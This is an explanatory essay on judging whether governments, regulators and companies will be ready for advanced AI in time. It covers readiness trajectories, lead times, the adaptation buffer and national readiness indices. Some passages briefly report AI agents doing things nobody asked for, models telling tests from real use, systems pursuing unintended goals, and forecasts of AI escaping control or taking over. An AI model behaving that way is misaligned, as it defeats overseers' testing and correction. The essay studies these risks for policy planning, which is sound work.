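# Measuring whether institutions will be ready for advanced AI in time

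## Why a readiness score at one date does not show whether preparation will be in time

AI readiness is the ability of governments, companies and societies to cope with what AI systems can do. Several organisations publish readiness ratings, mostly as a single number or grade for each country or company, and mostly for the year they collected the data. A government cannot tell from such a rating whether its hospitals and regulators will be able to deal with a particular danger, such as an AI system that can help a novice make a biological weapon, by the time that system exists. It also needs to know how fast those institutions are improving and how long they have until then.

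Two hypothetical countries each need a readiness score of 80 out of 100 to handle an AI capability that will arrive in four years. Country A scores 60 today and gains 2 points a year. Country B scores 40 and gains 12 points a year.

| Invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Score today | 60 | 40 |
| Gain per year | 2 | 12 |
| Score after two years | 64 | 64 |
| Score after four years | 68 | 88 |
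| Years needed to reach 80 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Early (+) or late (−) | −6 years | +0.7 years |

Country A scores well above country B today. Their scores are equal after two years, so an assessor who looked only then might call them equally prepared. But B reaches 80 about eight months before the capability arrives, while A reaches it six years after.

*Readiness* is an institution's ability to perform a named function, such as detecting and containing an AI incident, when the need comes. The *required level* is the readiness needed to handle a named AI capability, which is 80 in this example. A *readiness trajectory* is the path of readiness over time, described by its present level, rate of change and where it is heading. The *arrival date* is the date the capability first creates the danger that the institution must handle. The *margin* is the arrival date minus the date the institution reaches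 the required level, so a negative margin means the institution is late.

The arithmetic is a single division:

years to ready = (required level − present level) / yearly gain

Country A needs (80 − 60) / 2 = 10 years to reach a score of 80, and country B needs (80 − 40) / 12 = 3.3 years. Dividing the same gaps by the four years remaining gives the pace each country needs. A would have to gain 5 points a year, two and a half times its current rate. B needs 10 points a year and currently gains 12, but that margin is small. If B's gain slips to 9 points a year, it will be about five months late, and if the capability arrives a year early, B will be four months late even if it keeps gaining 12. With so small a margin, an assessor would do better to estimate the probability of being ready in time than to rely on a single predicted date.

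The formula also makes the generous assumptions that the yearly gain stays constant, that a point means the same thing every year, and that the required level stays fixed, although that level may well change as a capability spreads. Institutions also cannot be built one point at a time. Suppose that B's last 20 points depend on a new incident-response agency, which takes five years to set up. Those five years are its *lead time*, the time from the decision to build an institution or safeguard until it works. If B decides today, the agency will open a year after the capability arrives, however fast B's score has been rising. To be ready in time, B had to decide by the arrival date minus the lead time, which was a year ago.

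Published scores usually show only the current level of readiness. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how well 31 countries and other jurisdictions are prepared for the possibility that AI systems turn out to be sentient. It combines six weighted categories into one score, which is a typical format. The United Kingdom came first with 49 out of 100. That figure doesn't show whether the country had 30 points or 48 the year before, or what score would be enough. Rost calls the index a preliminary baseline and lists data collection over time among its remaining needs.

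### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

People worried about governing technology too late long before today's AI. The best-known statement of the problem, which writers on technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma, comes from the British scholar of technology David Collingridge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because firms have invested, customers have arranged their lives around the product, and both will resist a change.

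*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Anyone measuring readiness faces the same problem, because they have to set the required level before there is good evidence about the danger.

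According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised making choices that can be corrected rather than relying on better forecasting. This meant keeping several options open, favouring those with low fixed costs, and making sure that mistakes are found early and are cheap to repair. Collingridge blamed inflexibility on long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and found these traits in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Spending many years building an agency commits a lot to a guess about what the danger will be, and if the guess is wrong, starting again takes just as long.

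*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. Advocates of pollution control often lost at first, but the harm came from known substances acting in known ways, and their case became easier to win as traffic grew. In civil aviation and nuclear power, nobody could fully analyse how such complex systems might fail, so operators built in redundant protection. They could do this because there were relatively few facilities, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle.

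The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. If a regulator is five years late on exhaust fumes, people breathe bad air for five years, which is serious, but the air can recover. Being five weeks late with a defence against an engineered pandemic could be far worse. The margin in years therefore has to be read together with the kind of harm that happens during the delay.

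*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the weakly defined technologies. The harms of these technologies depend so much on how people use them that regulators have trouble both foreseeing the risk and deciding what to control.

The second old idea is the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. As a result, some activities end up under obsolete rules and others under none. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, which concerns what people know and can still change as one technology ages, the pacing problem compares the rates at which law and technology change, so a legal system can improve every year and still fall further behind. A United Nations panel described the current position in similar terms, according to Moon (2026), who covered its findings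 that July in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

Some of the lag is deliberate and sensible. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* points out that many inventions fail, so a regulator that wrote rules for each one as soon as it appeared would waste much of its effort. Rules written too soon can also be too strict in one place and too lax in another. Delay is therefore not always a failure, but it is harder to justify when the lead time is long. A regulator that waits for clarity and then needs five years to act is accepting that it will be five years late. It can shorten that delay somewhat by hiring staff and acquiring inspection powers while it is still deciding what the rules should be.

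Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, breaks the pacing problem, which is usually stated without figures, into three delays that an assessor could time. For robots' effects on work, these are how long the effects take to become reliably visible, how long institutions then take to begin a substantive response to a verified signal, and how long support takes to reach the workers or regions affected. A response counts when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also warns that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while most go unreported, so a short delay means little without an estimate of the share of deployments that are reported.

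### Measuring the capacity to adapt

Most early work on the risks of advanced AI focused on testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, and restricting who could use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls these capability-modifying interventions and argues that they will work less well over time, partly because training is getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 model cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. As the price falls, more developers can build a given capability, and some of them will release it without safeguards. Thieves may steal a protected model, and users with access to a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply. This spread also weakens the comparison with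 nuclear power, which could be controlled partly because there were few facilities.

As a complement, they propose *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, or spread among users. Adaptation changes society while taking the technology as given. The closest parallel is climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and building sea walls is adaptation.

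Bernardi and colleagues place measures along a chain of events. Developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation targets the last three steps. In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write personalised fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that the attack is less likely to happen (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are worth less to a foreign buyer (remedy).

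They use *resilience* to mean the capacity to adapt, which is the ability to keep repeating a three-step cycle: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then put the chosen ones in place and measure whether they work. In the example of the two invented countries, adaptation raises the score, while resilience has more to do with how fast the score rises. A society may have excellent defences against last year's attacks but no working way of producing defences against new ones.

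Any step in the cycle can be the slow one. The authors note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood, so the delay was not due to a lack of knowledge. They expect AI to strain the cycle more than most technologies, because problems may appear faster than institutions can put solutions in place, and some of the damage may be permanent.

The earlier paper offers concepts but no scores. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measurable indicators of vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (what a society can do straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (what it does over the longer term to prevent or soften shocks). Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data and found specific weaknesses, including in stockpiles for health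 emergencies and the cybersecurity of government bodies. They could not determine whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody had defined what would be enough and there were no comparable scores for other countries. They also call the framework "a point-in-time assessment" and suggest adding data over time in later versions. Their method can therefore help with the present level in the time-to-ready formula, but the required level and the yearly gain have to come from elsewhere.

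### Companies, regulators and whole societies

It matters whose readiness is being measured. A company that develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) has to test its models, guard them against theft and shut them off when something goes wrong. A regulator has to find out what companies are doing and be able to make them change it. A society needs hospitals that can handle an unusual outbreak and utilities that can restore power after an attack. These abilities grow at different speeds, and one can improve while another declines.

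A readiness score can go out of date because companies keep deploying AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework of Gandhi and colleagues to companies that sell AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. It aims to capture what a company contributes over time, "rather than snapshots of a society's current state". In its account, a company adds to coping capacity when it gives customers monitoring tools and help with incidents, but it also adds to vulnerability as it gains customers, because each hospital or power company that comes to depend on agents is another place where a failure would do harm. A company can therefore improve its own safety practices every year while society becomes more exposed.

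AI developers also have limited reason to pay for other people's defences because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, they bear only part of the losses from the risks they create. Known spending on resilience is small compared with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Even within the companies, different parts of preparation do not all improve together. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Over the same period, reliable testing before release became harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use. A count of policies would therefore have shown progress in a year when the ability to detect dangerous capabilities may have declined.

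Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust their safeguards to the country in which they release a model, giving less priority to an AI system's hacking skills where cyber defences are strong. A company might then relax its precautions as a society grows more resilient, which could be reasonable if the society's score is right.

Regulators prepare on a different schedule from companies. In September 2026, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their agents had done things nobody asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, while governments were mostly still debating and drafting. This is a newsletter's impression, not a measurement, but it illustrates why a single figure combining companies and regulators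 would mislead. If the companies reach their required level two years early and the regulator reaches its own two years late, the average margin is zero, even though for two years nobody can compel a company to pause.

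## Deciding what has to be ready and by what date

In the example of countries A and B, the required score and the arrival date were given. A real assessor has to choose them, and the phrase "ready for advanced AI" is little help, because advanced AI can do many different things and no single institution guards against all of them. The assessor can make readiness measurable by splitting it into pairs, each matching one AI capability with one function that has to work when that capability becomes dangerous.

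One such pair is AI that finds software flaws and the patching of critical systems, which means installing corrected software in places such as power stations and hospitals. Patching is a narrow enough function to time, whereas "cybersecurity" is too broad, since a country might have excellent cybercrime police and still take months to correct a known flaw in its water pumps. After someone finds a flaw, the supplier writes a correction, and the operator tests and installs it, which at some plants has to wait until the machinery stops for maintenance. Attackers study published corrections to find the original flaw, so the days between publication and installation are especially dangerous. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it does much less to speed up installation at a plant that can't stop until spring. The assessor should therefore measure how long operators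 take to install a correction, not how many flaws an agency reports.

Another pair starts from automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. The function is outside oversight, which requires people who don't work for the company to see what is happening, judge whether it is safe, and get the company to change course if it isn't.

| | AI that finds software flaws | Automated AI research |
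|---|---|---|
| Function that must work | Patching of critical systems | Outside oversight of the research |
| Required level (invented) | 95% of operators install an urgent correction within three days | Reviewers reach a judgement within four weeks and can order a halt |
| Start of the danger | When attackers can get the capability | When the company comes to rely on it internally |

A recent review gives some idea of the present level of oversight. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's survey of its staff was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence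 that had appeared since the model's release.

So outsiders can catch mistakes, but they act more slowly and have less power than the invented standard in the table requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has no power to order the company to do anything about it.

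### Misuse and the adaptation buffer

Criminals and terrorists can misuse a capability only once they have access to it, so for misuse the arrival date is roughly when the capability spreads beyond the few companies that can build it first. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

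Toner argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and building safeguards into the models. She accepts that AI may make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society can't yet reliably prevent them. But she disagrees about how long such restrictions can last.

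Toner, like Bernardi and colleagues, points out that any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper to reach, even though each new best model costs more to train. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a small number of enormous computing clusters, but to monitor a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more and more people who need less and less equipment. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that AI that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

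Toner would use the buffer to prepare defences, for example by helping infrastructure operators rework their security, putting the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and stockpiling protective equipment for outbreaks. Governments and companies can also lengthen the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while, which delays their spread, and by improving forecasts, which gives earlier notice. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. When she wrote, she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun.

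An assessor can use the buffer to work out which defences can wait until a dangerous ability has been demonstrated. Suppose, with invented figures, that freely available models match a dangerous hacking ability two years after a frontier model first shows it. An eighteen-month training programme for utilities can start after the demonstration and still finish in time. Replacing the utilities' oldest control systems takes five years, so that project has to start three years before the demonstration, based only on a forecast.

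Supporters of tighter controls can use the same arithmetic in reply to Toner. If the most important defences take longer to prepare than the buffer allows, more time is needed, and restricting access is one of the few ways to get it. Toner accepts much of this. She favours targeted delays and suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation would be content with a year or two. She objects to restriction without an end date, which she expects to become both invasive and ineffective. The five-year project is compatible with her objection, but it means that the length of a delay should be based on the lead times of the defences it is meant to protect.

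Others reply that defenders can always use better models than attackers have. Toner thinks this will partly work in some cases. In the patching example, a better model would help the supplier write a patch sooner, but a utility would still have to install it.

Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Critical infrastructure might be too hard to overhaul. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also restricts the argument to misuse, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control.

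### Danger that starts inside the company

An AI company can create the dangers of automated research without selling or publishing anything. If its systems do most of the research, staff may no longer understand the changes they approve for the next model, or may fail to notice that the systems are pursuing a goal nobody intended. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, criticises rules that focus on deployment because some of the most serious future risks may come from companies' internal use of AI. A regulator that examines each model just before its release would be too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

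According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" in ways that people would struggle to understand and control. Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. This is internal monitoring, so an assessor should score it separately from outside oversight.

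For this pair there may be no adaptation buffer in Toner's sense. The public learns of an internal capability when the company chooses to disclose it, and by then the company may have relied on it for months. Developers also have some control over the arrival date. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers in September 2026 to slow down improving their models so that safety measures could catch up. A slowdown would give overseers more time but would not itself make them better at their work.

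### Evidence on arrival dates

The most detailed evidence on automated AI research comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

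The public part of the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

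Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The investigation is therefore good evidence that the acceleration is real, but weaker evidence of its exact size. It also shows how heavily outside oversight still depends on a company's permission.

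Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Zinner, the company meets it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration seems likely. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not say which models it expected or when it expected them.

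It is sensible to base a warning on expectation, because the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time the trend appears in test scores. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. A single crossing date can also fit the evidence poorly. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. When estimates are this close to the threshold, an assessor would do better to record a period of several months than a single day.

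Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the doubling implies a much larger change in how the research gets done. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra speed. If the two used to contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

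Researchers also need computing for experiments, which AI labour can't replace. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, the rate of software progress varies with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also allows for good ideas getting harder to find, and estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times for the researchers themselves. She calls this very uncertain, although it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. Even if the true speed-up is only half her estimate, outside reviewers are trying to follow work that moves several times faster than they are used to.

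Other evidence points to later dates, at least for full automation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Epoch also tried six models on its own everyday work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR itself reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training models.

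These results are compatible with a doubled pace, because a company can work twice as fast with AI systems that still fail to invent a training method on their own. Epoch asked the models to do the whole job alone and compared them with a single human method, whereas Anthropic's researchers use AI for the parts it does well.

Forecasts for the later stages vary by more than a decade. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two forecasters how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and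 Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at around 20%, but both agreed that either probability was high enough to require a plan.

The relevant date depends on the function being assessed. If oversight has to work once a company relies on AI for much of its research, the arrival date is about now, and Erdil's 2040 forecast gives no extra time. If an institution has to supervise a company whose research runs without people, the arrival date falls roughly between 2027 and 2040. None of these forecasts covers the spread of AI that finds software flaws. To estimate that date, an assessor would add the expected buffer to the date when a frontier model shows the ability.

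### A required level that rises

In the example so far, the countries have needed a fixed score of 80, but the required level can rise while they prepare. As AI that can find software flaws spreads, more attackers use it, and they strike sooner after a patch is released. A hospital that was safe installing patches within a month may then need to install them within a week.

Suppose the required level rises by 4 points a year. An institution becomes ready when its own score catches up:

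present level + yearly gain × years = required level + yearly rise × years

Solving for the number of years gives

years to ready = (required level − present level) / (yearly gain − yearly rise)

Country B, which starts at 40 and gains 12 points a year, now needs 40 / (12 − 4) = 5 years instead of 3.3. The capability still arrives in four years, so B goes from being ready eight months early to a year late, even though it improves at the same rate as before. Country A starts 20 points short and gains only 2 points a year, so it falls another 2 points behind every year and never becomes ready. The same is true of any country that starts below the required level and gains 4 points a year or less.

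| Invented figures | Required level | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| After two years | 88 | 64 | 64 |
| After four years | 96 | 68 | 88 |
| After five years | 100 | 70 | 100 |

To be ready in four years, each country has to add the yearly rise of 4 points to the pace it needed before. A needs 9 points a year instead of 5, and B needs 14 instead of 10.

Because the formula divides by the difference between two rates, small errors in either rate matter more than they would if the requirement were fixed. With a fixed requirement, a fall in B's gain from 12 points to 9 would delay it by about a year. With the requirement rising by 4 points, the same fall would delay it by three years. If faster AI progress doubled that rise to 8 points, B would need ten years even if its gain stayed at 12. B also catches up exactly at 100, the highest possible score, so if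 it were any slower it could score 100 and still not be ready.

The rise for a fixed capability will probably end once everyone who wants to misuse the capability can get it. Oversight of AI research is different, because overseers have to understand the frontier, which keeps moving as long as companies improve their models. A reviewer who gets slightly better every year may resemble country A.

### Whether there is a deadline at all

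The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that institutions are racing against a date. They regard AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how fast people and organisations change the way they work. In their view, this takes years or decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, which leaves time to build resilience through ordinary policy. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI poses risks of misuse but warn about how much drastic remedies demand. Nuclear nonproliferation, for example, has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Someone who shares this view could reasonably worry that a countdown would push governments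 into emergency measures they would later regret.

They are right that there is no single deadline, which is a good reason to work with pairs. Slow diffusion also delays harms that depend on wide adoption, such as the failure of AI agents that thousands of hospitals have come to rely on. But it is less reassuring in the two examples here. An attacker can use a new hacking tool without retraining a workforce or satisfying a safety regulator, and one capable group can do damage while most businesses are still running pilot projects. AI companies also adopt their own models before anyone else does.

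Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk is about how quickly AI will change the outside world once it can do most intellectual work. Many people who aren't very worried, she argues, expect that kind of AI soon but expect the world to change slowly afterwards. She suggests measuring the speed of change by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work in these fields. A figure close to one would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

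Advanced AI may arrive suddenly because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra's simplest extrapolation from METR's findings gives superintelligence within a year. She calls it naive, and it could fail if experiments run short of computing power or if test scores overstate ability at real work. Some experienced people still take the possibility seriously. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI alignment researcher, predicted in November that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. It also notes that many sceptics remain.

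Recent experience suggests that outsiders would get little notice of a sudden change. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that, apart from a single jump, the pace had barely changed. The acceleration became clear when Anthropic's internal models were included. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that tests are also becoming less informative. The full title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

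An assessor can start work before settling this argument. The arrival date in the formula is later if AI spreads slowly and earlier if it takes off suddenly, but ordinary policy has a lead time in either case. If the danger may come before a planned reform can work, the country should look for something it can finish sooner.

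## Finding a trend in national AI readiness indices

An assessor who has a required level and an arrival date still needs a country's present level and its yearly gain. National AI readiness indices are a possible source for both, and several come out in repeated editions. However, the difference between one year's score and the next is often a misleading measure of the gain, because of how compilers make the scores and how often they change the method.

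### How compilers make a composite index

A *composite index* combines many indicators into a single score by scaling, weighting and adding them. The *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a good example because its method is simple. It rates 174 countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

The compilers can't observe preparedness directly, so they first choose indicators that should correlate with it. The IMF's indicators, which it took from eight institutions, include broadband subscriptions, science graduates, research spending, tariff rates and postal reliability. Some come from opinion surveys, such as how well people think the law adapts to digital business.

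The indicators then have to go on a common scale, since nobody can add phones per hundred people to a percentage of national income. The IMF scales each one like this:

scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The country with the lowest figure gets 0 and the country with the highest gets 1. A scaled value of 0.6 means a country is 60% of the way from the worst performer to the best. It doesn't show how good the best performer is.

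The IMF sorts its indicators into four dimensions (digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics) and takes simple averages, first within each dimension and then across the four. Indicators in smaller dimensions therefore get more weight. The infrastructure dimension has ten entries and the regulation dimension has two, so if every entry counts once, the adaptability of the law makes up an eighth of the total and fixed telephone lines a fortieth.

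The last step is aggregation, usually by taking an average. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country scores 80 for AI research and 20 for emergency response. Its ordinary average is 50, but its geometric mean (the square root of 80 × 20) is only 40, because the geometric mean penalises uneven scores. The choice of average also affects the trend. If the country adds 10 points to either score, its ordinary average rises to 55. Its geometric mean rises to 42 if the points go to research and to 49 if they go to emergency response. An assessor concerned with containing AI incidents would want to know which score had improved.

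Rost tried both averages on the Sentience Readiness Index. Most countries' ranks barely changed, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th because it scored only 5 out of 100 for how well its professions are prepared. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) limits this kind of compensation differently, by applying a penalty to a country's final score if its government uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, however good its policies are.

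### Readiness to adopt AI and readiness for its dangers

Most of these indices measure how well a country could use AI. The IMF describes its index as measuring preparedness for adoption. Some of its indicators, such as retraining programmes and social protection, would help people who lose their jobs to AI. None of its indicators covers testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting AI incidents or shutting a system down. Singapore scored 0.80, near the top, according to NDTV. That score is good evidence of fast internet and a skilled workforce, but weak evidence that anyone would notice an AI agent misbehaving in the power grid. The IMF also advises against using the index to rank countries, because so much of the data comes from people's perceptions.

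The best-known index is the *Government AI Readiness Index* from Oxford Insights, an advisory firm that works with governments. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2025) rates 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Resilience comes closest to readiness for danger, though it also covers the economic and environmental strains of adopting AI. A country can rank much higher than another overall but score much lower on resilience. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th, with 97 for public sector adoption and 43 for resilience, while Kenya ranks 68th, with 62 for public sector adoption and 71 for resilience. Someone worried about AI incidents would learn more from the resilience scores than from the overall ranking.

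The AGILE Index, from a group of research institutes in Beijing, is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, rate 40 countries with 43 indicators. Their four pillars cover AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments such as laws and strategies, and governance effectiveness. The total therefore mixes the size of a country's AI industry with its ability to govern that industry. High-income countries average 48 for AI development and 58 for governance instruments, while the other countries average 24 and 38. But the poorer group scores slightly higher on the governance environment, partly because it is less exposed to AI risks. A country can get credit on that pillar for having had few AI incidents, which may only mean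 that it uses little AI.

The same group also makes an AI safety version of AGILE. Yi Zeng, who leads the project, co-led a newer assessment with two others that directly covers preparation for the dangers of frontier AI.

### The November 2026 assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators across six dimensions. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The assessors used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Fixed rules then turned the answers into a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The assessment covers laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and enforcement, exercises and other actions from the start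 of 2024 up to that date.

The World Internet Conference uses no weights, country totals or rankings. A country's tier depends on its own arrangements, so it can't fall just because a leading country improves. The Conference treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and reports how many countries reach them.

| Dimension | A stronger indicator | A weaker indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: about two-thirds | Laws, policies and ethical rules: more than half |
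| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research and risk modelling: nearly half | Controls on deployment: about one-fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: more than 40% | Incident reporting: about one-quarter |
| Monitoring and response | Identifying signs of risk: about two-thirds | Incident response and review: about 40% |
| Accountability | Managing what AI agents may do: about one-third | Legal division of responsibility: about one-quarter |
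| International coordination and capacity building | Taking part in international bodies: more than half | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: under 30% |

Most of these countries have standards and attend the international meetings, but far fewer have shown that they can stop a dangerous system or learn from an accident. This difference is more useful than any overall score to an assessor working with named functions. The World Internet Conference concludes that present readiness does not fully match what the main risks require.

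Part of the contrast comes from the scoring rules, though. A country reaches tier A for standards if it has adopted a national AI standard, which can be a copy of an international one, takes part in the relevant international committee, and has one further arrangement such as a certification scheme. To reach tier A for deployment controls, it must have powers to suspend or withdraw an AI system and must have used such powers, or otherwise restricted a system, since 2024. A country with strong powers but no occasion to use them gets a B at best. Tier A for incident reporting similarly requires a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and at least one incident that officials have publicly dealt with. The two-thirds and the one-fifth therefore reflect requirements that differ in difficulty. Requiring action makes the lower figures more credible as evidence of ability, but they may understate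 how many countries could act if they had to.

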